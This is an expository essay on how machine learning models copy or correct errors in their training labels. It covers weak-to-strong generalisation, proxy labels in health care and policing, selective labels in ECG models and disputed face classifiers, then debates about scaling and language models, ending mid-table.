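A larger model (the student) trained on a smaller model's labels (the teacher's) can correct some of the teacher's mistakes instead of copying them. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) explains that this happens when the student can't fit those mistakes without also making new ones on examples that the teacher labelled correctly.

Moses Charikar and colleagues (2024) proved a simple version for predictions on a numerical scale. Let *t* be the true answers, *w* the weak teacher's labels and *g* the student's answers after it has fitted *w* as closely as it can. Write *E*(*a*, *b*) for the average squared difference between *a* and *b*. Suppose that the student can represent the true answers, and that whenever it can represent two rules it can also represent any average of them. Then

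*E*(*g*, *t*) ≤ *E*(*w*, *t*) − *E*(*g*, *w*).

The student's true error is at most the teacher's error minus the remaining disagreement between the two. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student still differs from the teacher by 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

The proof uses the fact that the student's possible rules form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. The region contains *t*, and *g* is its closest point to *w*. The lines from *g* to *w* and from *g* to *t* must therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, since otherwise moving slightly from *g* towards *t* would bring the student closer to *w*. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the side opposite it is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, which gives the inequality.

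If the student can represent the teacher's labels exactly, *g* equals *w*, so both the disagreement and the gain are zero. The student therefore improves on the teacher only if something stops it from fitting the errors, much as the firm's blurry camera helped because it couldn't show faces. A large model has enough parameters to fit the errors, so the obstacle may be that developers retrain only the last layer or use too few examples for the student to learn the pattern. The assumption about averages is reasonable when they retrain only the last layer, but not when they retrain the whole network.

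*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the result to probabilistic predictions. It also gives upper and lower limits on the strong model's classification error, which depend mainly on the quality of the weak model and on the training objective. It recommends that developers avoid training the strong model for too long, because it will overfit the weak labels. This agrees with the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues observed.

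Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found that student models gain more from supervisors whose mistakes overlap less with their own, and that language models are making more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If these findings hold, a developer who replaces human annotators with a strong model may get fewer label errors, but the remaining errors will be harder for the next model to correct.

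### Systematic and random error as models grow

A language model that has copied a label error should repeat it on most runs, whereas random word sampling may lead it to answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated consistent error from inconsistent error, in work from a research programme at Anthropic. They used the decomposition

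error = bias² + variance,

where bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and a model is right on 70% of runs. Its average is 0.3 short of the target, so bias² is 0.09 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Together these make the 30% error, of which 70% comes from variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has no variance, and all its error is bias.

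The researchers tested how the share of error from variance changes with model size. They gave multiple-choice questions to the Qwen3 family of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and grouped the questions by how long the largest model took to reason about them. Total error fell with size in every group. On the easiest questions, the share from variance also fell, so the remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose, although the trend was noisy.

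They also trained small networks of increasing size to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger networks reduced their systematic error (bias) faster than their inconsistency (variance).

The BERT models of Zhong and colleagues show a similar pattern, though their variation came from retraining the model, not from repeated runs. Bias² fell from 0.203 in the smallest model to 0.111 in the largest, while total variance hardly changed (0.053 and 0.050), so the share of error from variance rose from 21% to 31%.

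In these experiments, scale often reduced consistent errors faster than inconsistent ones. This doesn't show that larger models correct mistakes in their training labels, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with well-defined answers and believed that none had a meaningfully wrong target. They split bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended, and their experiments concerned only the first. Where the objective is wrong, they worry that the second part will come to dominate as the model's other errors shrink.

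Hägele and colleagues' best-supported finding is that the longer a model reasons or acts, the larger the share of its error that comes from variance. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a model steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have, and that choosing the training objective well therefore becomes relatively more important. The strongest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so the exact shares are probably out of date.

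When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. Averaging therefore won't remove copied errors. A firm that averages 30 runs of its classifier will get steadier answers, but if the classifier has learned that turned backs mean "no", it will still miss the person facing the window.

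### Conditions for copying and for correction

| | Favours copying | Favours correction |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label for a recognisable type of input | Wrong | Right |
| Pattern of the errors | Simple for this model to predict | Random, or hard for this model to predict |
| Earlier training | None, or gives the model no clearer idea of the task than the labels do | Has made the intended category familiar |
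| Training on the flawed labels | Long, with many examples | Short, or limited to a small part of the model |
| Source of the labels | Makes the same mistakes as the model | Makes different mistakes |

The table has no row for size because size affects several of the rows in opposite ways. A larger network can recognise finer types of input and predict more complicated errors, which makes it more likely to copy them. If it has learned from broad data, it is also more likely to have a good version of the intended category already, which makes it more likely to correct errors. The tendency to correct seems to have been stronger in OpenAI's language tasks, and the tendency to copy in the ImageNet comparison, but no experiment here varied size, earlier training and type of error separately.

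The last two rows also differ in how long they protect a model. Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited examples should eventually imitate its supervisor perfectly. A correction that depends on a short training run may therefore disappear when the developers collect more labels.

Whether a larger network would help the firm's camera depends on why the labels are wrong. If tired annotators occasionally clicked the wrong button, a larger network trained on more photographs should do well. If the labels came from an old detector that failed in irregular ways, a large network with broad pretraining would probably correct some of the failures after brief fine-tuning. But the firm's annotators labelled every person facing away "no" because no face was visible. That rule is simple and has no exceptions, and any network trained on photographs of people will already recognise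 faces, so a larger network would probably learn the rule and repeat the error.

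## Proxy labels in medicine, policing and the reading of faces

The firm asked its annotators about frontal faces because a face is quicker to spot than an elbow behind a monitor. Developers of real systems make a similar substitution when the thing they care about is expensive or impossible to record. They train on a proxy label, which is a measurable substitute, such as medical spending for illness or arrests for crimes.

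### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are scarce, so the health systems use software to choose candidates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used products. The software uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medication and costs but not race, to predict the patient's costs the following year. The hospital they studied automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The researchers had scores and medical records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white ones.

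The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so an auditor who checked only costs would have found almost nothing to report. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

In the medical records, however, Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Clinical measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more anaemia than white patients with the same score.

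The two findings fit together because a Black patient costs, on average, $1,801 a year less than a white patient with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, jobs that leave little time for appointments, distrust of doctors and doctors' own biases. Suppose each condition leads to $2,000 of spending for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A perfect predictor of cost would give both a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five a score of $8,000. More claims data or a larger model would only bring an imperfect predictor's scores for these patients closer to $8,000.

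The researchers then trained new predictors on the hospital's own data, again without race, and changed only the label. When they trained on total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% of scores were Black, compared with 26.7% when they trained on the number of active chronic conditions. The top group chosen by cost accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the group chosen by conditions. This 4.4-point gap was the largest difference in performance on any outcome they compared, so the usual accuracy figures barely reflected how much the choice of label mattered.

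The study's abstract reports a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, based on a different calculation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This calculation uses data on the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no program would have in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

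Doctors who reviewed the candidates corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and enrolling those with the most predicted conditions would have given 29.2%.

A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy, because a condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. This label too may make patients with poor access to care look healthier than they are.

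### More inputs, worse predictions

Engineers who can't replace a proxy label might hope to compensate with more information about each person. In the final version of their study of arrests and neighbourhoods, published in 2024, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a formula for when this backfires. If the simple model and the richer one with an extra feature both predict the proxy as well as their inputs allow, then, measuring error by the average squared difference from the true outcome,

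richer model's error − simple model's error = G − 2C.

Here G is how much the extra feature reduces error on the *proxy*, and C is the average covariance between the richer model's prediction and the true outcome among cases with the same inputs to the simple model. G is never negative, and it adds to the richer model's error on the true outcome. That error is lower than the simple model's only if C is more than half of G. If the proxy is the true outcome, C equals G and the richer model's error is lower by G.

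Their model of arrests shows how large the damage can be. All its variables have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so guessing the average for everybody gives an error of 1. Heavier policing in a neighbourhood leads to more arrests, but in the starkest case it has no relation to offending. With the strengths of the other links set to 0.4, as the researchers set them, the equations in the appendix to Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give these errors:

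| Inputs | Error on future arrests | Error on future offending |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Adding the neighbourhood reduces the error on arrests by 12% and raises the error on offending by 17%. The model is now worse at predicting offending than guessing the average for everyone. Any court that tested it against arrest records would think it had improved.

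Including neighbourhood does less harm if offending really is more common in heavily policed neighbourhoods. The researchers' simple test is to leave a feature out if, among people with the same record, it is related in opposite directions to arrests and offending. Neighbourhood meets that condition up to a correlation of about 0.09, but the same equations show that the simple model, which omits neighbourhood, performs better until the correlation reaches about 0.38. A feature can therefore pass the test and still do harm, as neighbourhood does between those two values.

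It's hard to tell which side of that line a real city falls on, because much crime never reaches the police. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used real rearrest records from 25,918 felony cases in a large US county and simulated the offending. Leaving out location improved predictions of offending if they assumed that, of two people with the same age and record, the one arrested in the more heavily policed area was less likely to offend again. Including location was better if they assumed that this person was sufficiently more likely to offend. The choice affects many people. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a 2019 count in which over 60% of Americans lived in places that use risk scores in pretrial release decisions, though many common tools already leave location out.

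Health data allow a more direct check, because illness is easier to observe than crime. The same researchers used an artificial dataset that Obermeyer's group had released to mimic the original patients. They trained two models to predict future cost, one on 150 features and the other on 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the model with fewer features found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and it also enrolled more Black patients. Past spending predicts future spending well, partly because the barriers that kept a patient's bills low last year will keep them low again.

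### More people with biased labels

If a classifier works badly for some group, the obvious remedy is to add more of its members to the training data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested whether this helps when the added people have biased labels. They made eight comparisons between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, such as men and women, using seven datasets that included census records, credit files and chest X-rays. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged and measured the gap in recall between the groups, averaged over ten runs.

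With the original labels, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight comparisons. Wrong labels often did more damage. In census data, mislabeling a fifth of the high-income women as lower-income widened the gap from 8 to 21 percentage points, as much as removing every woman from the training data.

This happens even though four fifths of those labels were still right and networks can tolerate much more random noise than that, because income is hard to predict from a census form and many people fall near the threshold. If a woman with certain characteristics has probability *p* of a high income, a classifier trained on the altered labels learns 0.8*p*. With a threshold of 0.5, she now needs a true probability of at least 62.5% to be classified as high-income, so women between 50% and 62.5% are now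 classified as low-income.

Ceccon and colleagues then combined the two kinds of bias. When a fifth of the positive labels were changed, leaving out the disadvantaged group made the gap smaller than including it in six of the eight comparisons, by 1 to 13 percentage points. They conclude that it may be preferable to omit the group completely, but the evidence for this is thin. Only the 13-point difference, for unmarried people in the census data, is larger than its standard deviation, and 7 of those points were already there with the original labels. The study better supports a weaker claim, that biased labels can cancel the benefit of adding people. Including women in the census data narrowed the gap by 13 points when their labels were unaltered, but did not narrow it when a fifth of their positive labels were wrong.

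The damage also depended on how easily the classifier could tell who belonged to the group. A network could identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, and the altered labels lowered recall for women but left it roughly stable for men. In a set of employment records, the other information gave only a weak clue to ethnicity, and the altered labels lowered recall for both groups, so the gap between them widened less. As with the barred 7s, a larger model that picks up finer clues to group membership would be more exposed to this error, although the study did not vary model size.

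### When only tested patients have labels

The cost data included a cost for every patient, but for many diseases, only the patients a doctor decided to test have a label. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies how this affects models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The models are used to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The syndrome includes heart attacks, some of which show up clearly on an ECG, and unstable angina, in which the ECG can look normal. To see which arteries are blocked, doctors thread a thin tube into them. This procedure, called catheterization, is reserved for patients they already suspect of having the syndrome.

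The researchers further trained three large ECG models on catheterized patients from an American hospital to predict who would need a stent or a bypass. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance. Among catheterized patients, the models scored 0.74 to 0.77. The researchers then tested the models' scores against major cardiovascular events within 30 days in untested patients, who made up far more of the hospital's emergency visits. The AUCs fell to between 0.38 and 0.48, so patients who had one of these events tended to get lower risk scores than patients who didn't.

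Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose 5% of patients have a form of the disease that an ECG can't show. Doctors test nine in ten patients with an abnormal ECG. When the ECG is normal, they test nine in ten patients with hidden disease, because of their symptoms or blood tests, but only one in ten of the others. Among *tested* patients, 32% of those with a normal ECG then have hidden disease, compared with 5% of those with an abnormal one. Suppose also that 2% of patients with a normal ECG and 20% of those with an abnormal one have disease that an ECG can show. The total risk among tested patients is then about 34% with a normal ECG and 25% with an abnormal one, so a model that learns these risks perfectly will assign a higher risk to patients with a normal ECG. Among untested patients, the risk is under 3% with a normal ECG and about 25% with an abnormal one.

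More data from tested patients would only teach the model this reversed ranking more precisely. Schubert and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that used exact probabilities instead of a trained model, so it had no estimation error. When testing was highly selective and 70% of cases were of the hidden kind, the AUC among untested patients was 0.38. Neither selective testing nor hidden disease caused the reversal by itself.

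The hospital comparison has a weakness because it uses different outcomes for tested and untested patients. A patient can have a major cardiovascular event for reasons other than a missed diagnosis, and not every missed case leads to one. A further experiment is more convincing because it changed only the training label and kept the patients and outcome the same. The researchers trained separate models on Chinese patients whose arteries had all been examined, then applied them to the untested Americans. The AUC was 0.71 for a model trained to detect acutely blocked arteries, 0.31 for one trained on unstable angina, and 0.52 for one trained on the broad diagnosis, which mixes the two. Among the tenth of patients with the lowest risk predicted by the unstable-angina model, 34% had an event within 30 days, compared with 6% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk.

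### What a photograph of a face reveals

Doctors know from other evidence that an ECG can miss unstable angina. Researchers have argued about whether photographs of faces contain the relevant information at all.

In *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation from Facial Images*, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski (2018) used 35,326 photographs from an American dating website. They labelled people gay or straight by the sex of the partners they were looking for. They used a face-recognition network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, then trained a simple classifier on those numbers. Given one photograph each of a gay and a straight man, the classifier correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 71% for women. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. Wang and Kosinski thought the results fitted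 a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face.

Picking the gay man from a pair of men, one gay and one straight, is much easier than finding gay men in a crowd. In a simulated group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, 47 of the 100 men the classifier ranked most likely to be gay were gay, even with five photographs of each man.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell (2018) argued that the sexual orientation classifier had probably learned how people present themselves. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that they could use the answers to seven yes-or-no questions, on topics such as makeup, hair length and glasses, to tell a lesbian from a straight woman 70% of the time when shown one of each, without a photograph. They also suggested that straight men more often hold the camera low, which makes the jaw look larger.

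Wang and Kosinski had said from the start that the classifier used grooming as well as fixed features. As evidence for fixed features, they reported that the classifier could identify the gay man in about 75% of pairs from the outline of the face alone. But an outline also changes with weight and camera angle. They also wanted to warn that governments could use such software against gay people, and that warning holds whichever features the classifier uses.

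John Leuner (2019) repeated the work with 20,910 photographs from other dating profiles. His version of the network was right for 68% of pairs of men and 77% of pairs of women, whereas the original had done better with men. Head angle was unrelated to orientation in his data, and changing a person's makeup, glasses or facial hair made little difference to the scores, which counts against the critics' specific suggestions. However, a model that saw only pictures blurred until little but brightness and colour remained still reached 63% for men and 72% for women. At least part of the signal therefore doesn't need a recognisable face, and neither study can show how much depends on the face's shape.

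*Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images* (Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, 2016) used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men, 730 of them convicted criminals or wanted suspects. Its best network was about 90% accurate at telling these men from the others. The police had supplied or published the pictures of the 730, while the researchers had collected the rest from the web. The network could therefore have used any difference between the two sources to tell the groups apart.

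Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov (2017) noticed that in the few examples in Wu and Zhang's paper, the non-criminals wore white collars and seemed to be smiling slightly, while the criminals frowned. Wu and Zhang replied that they had cropped out the collars before training and that the criminals' pictures were ordinary identity photographs, not mugshots. They said they had controlled for obvious expressions, but conceded that they had not controlled for faint ones, such as a relaxed or strained face. They also estimated that only about 4% of the people their network flagged in the general population would be criminals, because criminals are rare.

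Wu and Zhang also defended their result by assigning the labels at random and training again. Accuracy fell to about 48%, which shows that the network wasn't just memorising. The test doesn't rule out that the network relied on a difference between the two sources, because random labels also break the link between source and label.

A later paper by other researchers reported 97% accuracy on a similar task, and its journal retracted it in 2020 because the authors had not sought ethical approval. Kevin Bowyer and colleagues (2020) pointed out that this paper, too, took its criminal and non-criminal faces from different sources. The criminal faces were scans of printed mugshots, while the others were ordinary digital photographs. High accuracy on such data can't show that criminals' faces differ from other people's.

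### Matching the remedy to the fault

Illness exists and doctors can measure it, so the hospital's algorithm relied on a bad measure of a real category. A better label fixes much of the problem, as switching from cost to chronic conditions did. If good labels are too expensive to collect for everyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting them for a small sample and using it to decide which inputs to leave out. Without such a sample, developers have to rely on assumptions about how the proxy arises. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) propose criteria for biased proxies, expressed as cause-and-effect diagrams that make those assumptions explicit.

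Unstable angina is equally real, but a perfect label for it would not help a model given only an ECG. The model needs other inputs, such as symptoms and blood tests, or a narrower target, such as blocked arteries that do show on the recording. Reweighting the tested patients to resemble everyone else is not enough if the weights come from the ECG alone. In Schubert's simulation, it worked only when the weights also used what the doctors had known. With any of these remedies, developers need to test the model on the people it will be used for, including those not sent for the procedure.

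Wang and Kosinski's label was reasonable too, since people usually know which partners they want. Their photographs also contained some information about sexual orientation, but perhaps not in the structure of the faces. It is fair to say that their classifier predicts orientation from dating photographs. To support a claim about facial structure, someone would have to photograph gay and straight people in the same way, with the same lighting and no makeup, and measure how accurate the classifier remained.

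The dispute over criminality is about whether the category exists at all. A conviction records what a court did, which depends on the law, the police and the quality of the defence lawyer. Wu and Zhang needed convicts to share a lasting trait that other people lack and that is visible in the face. Cleaner photographs could remove the smiles and the differences between sources, but if that trait doesn't exist, neither better labels nor a different training set can produce a detector of criminals. Developers could instead predict a recorded event, such as a conviction within two years, and describe the output that way. That category is real, but it has all the problems of using arrests as a proxy for crime.

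## Difference in degree and difference in kind

A better label fixed much of what was wrong with the hospital's algorithm, but it might not help a system meant to detect criminals at all. People often say that the first system falls short in degree and the second in kind, but this distinction is of little use until someone specifies which quantity would have to increase.

### Two definitions

Choose a quantity, such as the number of parameters, and hold everything else about a system fixed. Relative to that quantity, the system differs in degree from a second system if raising the quantity far enough would turn the first into the second. It differs in kind if no amount would. For classifiers, a simple standard for "turn into" is the share of inputs on which the two give different answers. Let S(q) be the first classifier when the quantity is q, T the second classifier, and ε the most disagreement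 one will tolerate. Then the two differ

- in degree, if S(q) and T disagree on at most ε of inputs for some q above the present value;
- in kind, if they disagree on more than ε for every such q.

As a network fits the firm's labels more closely, its error approaches 10%, the limit set by the conflict cases. If the tolerance is 5%, adding parameters won't make it a person detector, so it differs from one in kind relative to parameters. The difference is one of degree relative to corrected labels, because the same network detects people once the firm has relabelled all the conflict cases in the training set and retrained it.

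The same is true outside machine learning. A photograph of a closed suitcase won't show what is inside at any resolution, so in terms of resolution it differs in kind from an X-ray image. In terms of the light's frequency, the two differ only in degree, because visible light becomes X-rays if its frequency rises far enough.

"Scale" is ambiguous here because it covers several quantities, including the amount of training data and the number of layers. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) concludes that a transformer can't solve a task called the retrieval problem, at a given difficulty, unless it has a minimum number of layers. If a transformer is one layer short, more training data won't let it solve the task, but another layer could. It therefore differs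 from a successful transformer in kind if scaling means adding data, and in degree if scaling means adding layers. Yudkowsky's planet-sized network is ambiguous in the same way, because he did not say what else about the network would change as it grew.

### The repair test

In practice, it is often easier to ask what the smallest change is that would correct the system. I rank changes by how much of the existing set-up the developers would have to replace.

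| Smallest sufficient repair | Example |
|---|---|
| More of the same | The camera misses people in hats because it has seen only a few |
| Other labels | The camera rejects turned backs because annotators labelled them "no" |
| Other inputs | The camera can't see the person behind the pillar |
| Another architecture | A single face template blurs profiles and full faces together |

Only the first repair shows a difference in degree relative to scale. The test also requires someone to name an error, and therefore an intended category, before looking for the repair.

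Suppose a company takes the perfect smile detector that Yudkowsky granted Hibbard and sells it as a happiness detector. Of 1,000 people photographed, 600 are happy and 420 of those are smiling, while 100 of the 400 unhappy people are smiling out of politeness. The detector misclassifies 180 happy people and 100 unhappy ones, or 28% of the total. Training it on more photographs of smiles won't reduce these errors, because it already identifies smiles perfectly.

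New labels based on how people said they felt will help if the photographs contain other clues, such as posture. If the smile is the only clue, a network trained on the new labels will learn that 81% of smiling people are happy and 38% of the others are. With a threshold of 0.5, it will give the same answers as before. In that case, the company needs another input, such as the person's voice, or it could call the product a smile detector.

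A tide table can have the correct target and still differ in kind from a theory of tides, in that adding more years of past records won't let it predict everything the theory can. A harbour office can fit a sum of regular waves to years of measured water heights and predict next month's high tides without any theory of gravity. The office wants water heights and trains on water heights, so more years of records will make the table more accurate. But if engineers then dredge the harbour, records from the old channel may mislead, and no number of them will describe the new one. The office would need either new measurements or a physical model that takes the depth of the water as an input.

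Some critics make a similar point by comparing language models to epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy used to predict the planets' motions around a stationary Earth. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, the linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026) explain the comparison: enough epicycles can approximate any path, so a good fit is no evidence about why planets move as they do.

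The claim that a language model "only predicts words" describes its training target but doesn't name an error. The repair test can't be applied until an error is named, because different errors need different repairs. A model that repeats a popular myth may need a different prompt or different training answers, and one that doesn't know this morning's news needs another input.

The target also doesn't determine what a model learns in order to meet it. The next word should be "are" rather than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", although the nearest noun is singular. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, gave the correct verb a higher probability in every test sentence with a plural subject and in 79% of those with a singular one. People doing the task were right 85% of the time. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained networks on English-like text in which every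 subject stood right next to its verb, so "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun" fitted the text equally well. When other words came between subject and verb, the networks favored the verb that agreed with the subject, as people do.

### Language models and people

In *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language*, Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023) argue that networks of this sort differ in kind from human language users. On their account, children are born with a universal grammar that limits the options available to any language, and they need little experience to settle on the options of their own. Networks instead imitate speakers' behaviour, using far more words than any child hears.

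They give two examples. "The chicken is ready to eat" can mean that the chicken is hungry or that dinner is served, but ChatGPT took the chicken to be the food. In the second example, a white rabbit jumps out from behind the bushes, and "the animal" then looks around. When the two sentences are swapped so that "the animal" comes first, people take the rabbit to be a second creature, but ChatGPT did not. From these examples they conclude that "within the statistical enterprise, such errors cannot be diagnosed nor fixed". In terms of the repair test, they rule out more of the same and other labels, and hold that only a system built on different principles would fix the errors.

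Both examples concern the ChatGPT of 2023 and are poor evidence about current models. The first was weak evidence even then, because when Bever and colleagues changed "chicken" to "children", the program reported the ambiguity and called it disturbing. It could evidently represent both readings, so its answer about the chicken may only show which one it rated as likely.

The conclusion is also too strong. Engineers can fix an error without knowing which parameter caused it, because training calculates a correction for every parameter. Finding the cause is harder, but researchers have made some progress by altering parts of a network and seeing how its output changes. Futrell and Mahowald cite work that traced how a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

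In their 2026 response to critics, Futrell and Mahowald retried a test question from other sceptics. They asked the latest ChatGPT and Claude to pretend that "glart" means both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing, and then to say whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. They judged the answers excellent, though they admitted that they had picked an especially fanciful prompt and weren't sure of the answer themselves. One question marked by two defenders of language models can't show much about grammar in general, but the result is a good reason to repeat old tests before citing them.

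In a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, learns differently from a person. It needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. Baby talk is also nothing like the output of a half-trained model. Separately, Pinker argued that GPT-3 extrapolates text, whereas people use language mainly to express and perceive intentions.

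The second claim, that the training target is wrong, is independent of the first. A machine could learn exactly as children do and still be trained for the wrong purpose, or it could be trained to convey intentions and learn in a way that no child does. Correcting the target requires different labels, while changing how the machine learns requires a different architecture. Developers have already tried different labels on a large scale. After a model has learned to predict text, they train it further on instructions and on people's judgements of its answers. Futrell and Mahowald credit such methods with part of the recent progress in reasoning and long conversations.

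Pinker supported his view by saying that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. That is no longer true of language models. Futrell and Mahowald note that millions of people now regularly talk with chatbots, and that AI writes or helps to write a growing share of what people read. But this does not refute Pinker's first claim, that even a successor without GPT-3's blunders would not show that human language works like GPT. He compared such a model to an aeroplane, which can outfly a bird without flapping. Evidence for or against that claim has to come from how people and language models learn and what happens inside them.

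Futrell and Mahowald concede that models still need orders of magnitude more language than children do and learn things in a different order. They doubt that an inborn grammar explains the gap. Researchers have built grammatical tree structures into networks, which then learned from somewhat less text but still needed far more than a child does.

Bever and colleagues also cite the claim that networks will "happily learn" rules found in no human language. Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this by training models with GPT-2's design on ordinary English and on altered versions of it. One version shuffled the words by a fixed rule, and another put a marker exactly four tokens (words or pieces of words) from each verb. The models consistently learned real English faster. This contradicts the view that such networks have no bias toward human languages, but it doesn't show that the bias has the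 same cause as in humans. Futrell and Mahowald trace part of it to next-word prediction, which favours languages that keep related words close together.

People can learn impossible rules too, as Bever and colleagues acknowledge, though brain scans suggest that they do it with general problem-solving areas. I think the evidence supports a real difference between children and present models as learners, but not the stronger claim that no amount of training could produce a model that uses language as well as people do.

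### Plateaus

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in 2022 that GPT-3's mistakes showed it had no model of the world, and that more data would not give it one. He offered to bet that he and a colleague, Ernest Davis, could find plenty of reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day. The blogger Scott Alexander declined the bet because he expected them to succeed, but he disputed Marcus's inference from GPT-2 and GPT-3 that larger models would never reason like people. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, and GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many and made fewer mistakes. Alexander asked why some later model should not solve all reasoning problems if GPT-2 solved 20% of them and GPT-3 solved 40%.

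The two scores, 20% and 40%, don't show that scaling will fix the problem, either. If each new model closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 100%, the next scores are 55% and 66%. If each instead closes two thirds of the remaining distance to 50%, the next scores are 47% and 49%. Alexander claimed only that Marcus had not ruled out the first pattern, and he thought there was a roughly even chance that scaling would produce models of the world.

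Performance that stays flat as a model grows can still improve with further scaling. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When shown a single example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size up to 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or its training on next-word prediction, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which reads in one direction like GPT-3, improved markedly between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters and scored above chance without that change.

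This plateau would have looked the same if PaLM had failed. Calling a difference one of kind means claiming that it remains however much a quantity increases, but any experiment stops at some value. Establishing the claim requires an argument that covers all the values, such as that identical photographs must receive identical answers, or that a classifier that fits the labels perfectly is wrong on every conflict case. Nobody has such an argument for language models and grammar. Futrell and Mahowald cite theoretical evidence against a difference in kind, showing that networks of this general type can in principle implement rules that build sentences inside sentences.

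A plateau also doesn't show whether the machine is unsuitable or the target is wrong. An engineer who saw the camera's error level off as the networks grew, but knew nothing about the labels, might wrongly conclude that networks can't recognise people from behind.

Believers in scale can also make a claim that no plateau would refute. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) distinguishes a weak hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis is that a model's loss on new data falls along a predictable curve as computing power rises, and a flattening curve would refute it. The strong hypothesis is that new abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. A model's failure to show a new ability wouldn't refute it, because it doesn't specify which ability should appear or at what size, and its defenders can always ask for a larger model.

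### Sudden gains

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3's score on a test of short sums stayed close to zero across a wide range of sizes, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. They describe such a jump as a qualitative change, which in ordinary speech sounds like a change in kind.

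By the definitions here, if enlarging a model gave it an ability, the small model differed from the large one in degree relative to size, however abruptly the ability appeared. Water freezes suddenly as it cools, yet relative to temperature it differs from ice only in degree. The suddenness of a change affects only the shape of the curve between two systems, and they differ in kind only if no curve connects them.

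The suddenness may also come from the scoring. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) consider tests that give credit only when the whole answer is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets all L digits of an answer right with probability about *p*^L. Suppose the answers have ten digits and the loss per digit halves whenever the number of parameters grows tenfold. Since the loss is −ln *p*, a loss of 0.4 means *p* = e^(−0.4), or 67%.

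| Parameters | Loss per digit | Digits right | Average wrong digits in ten | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
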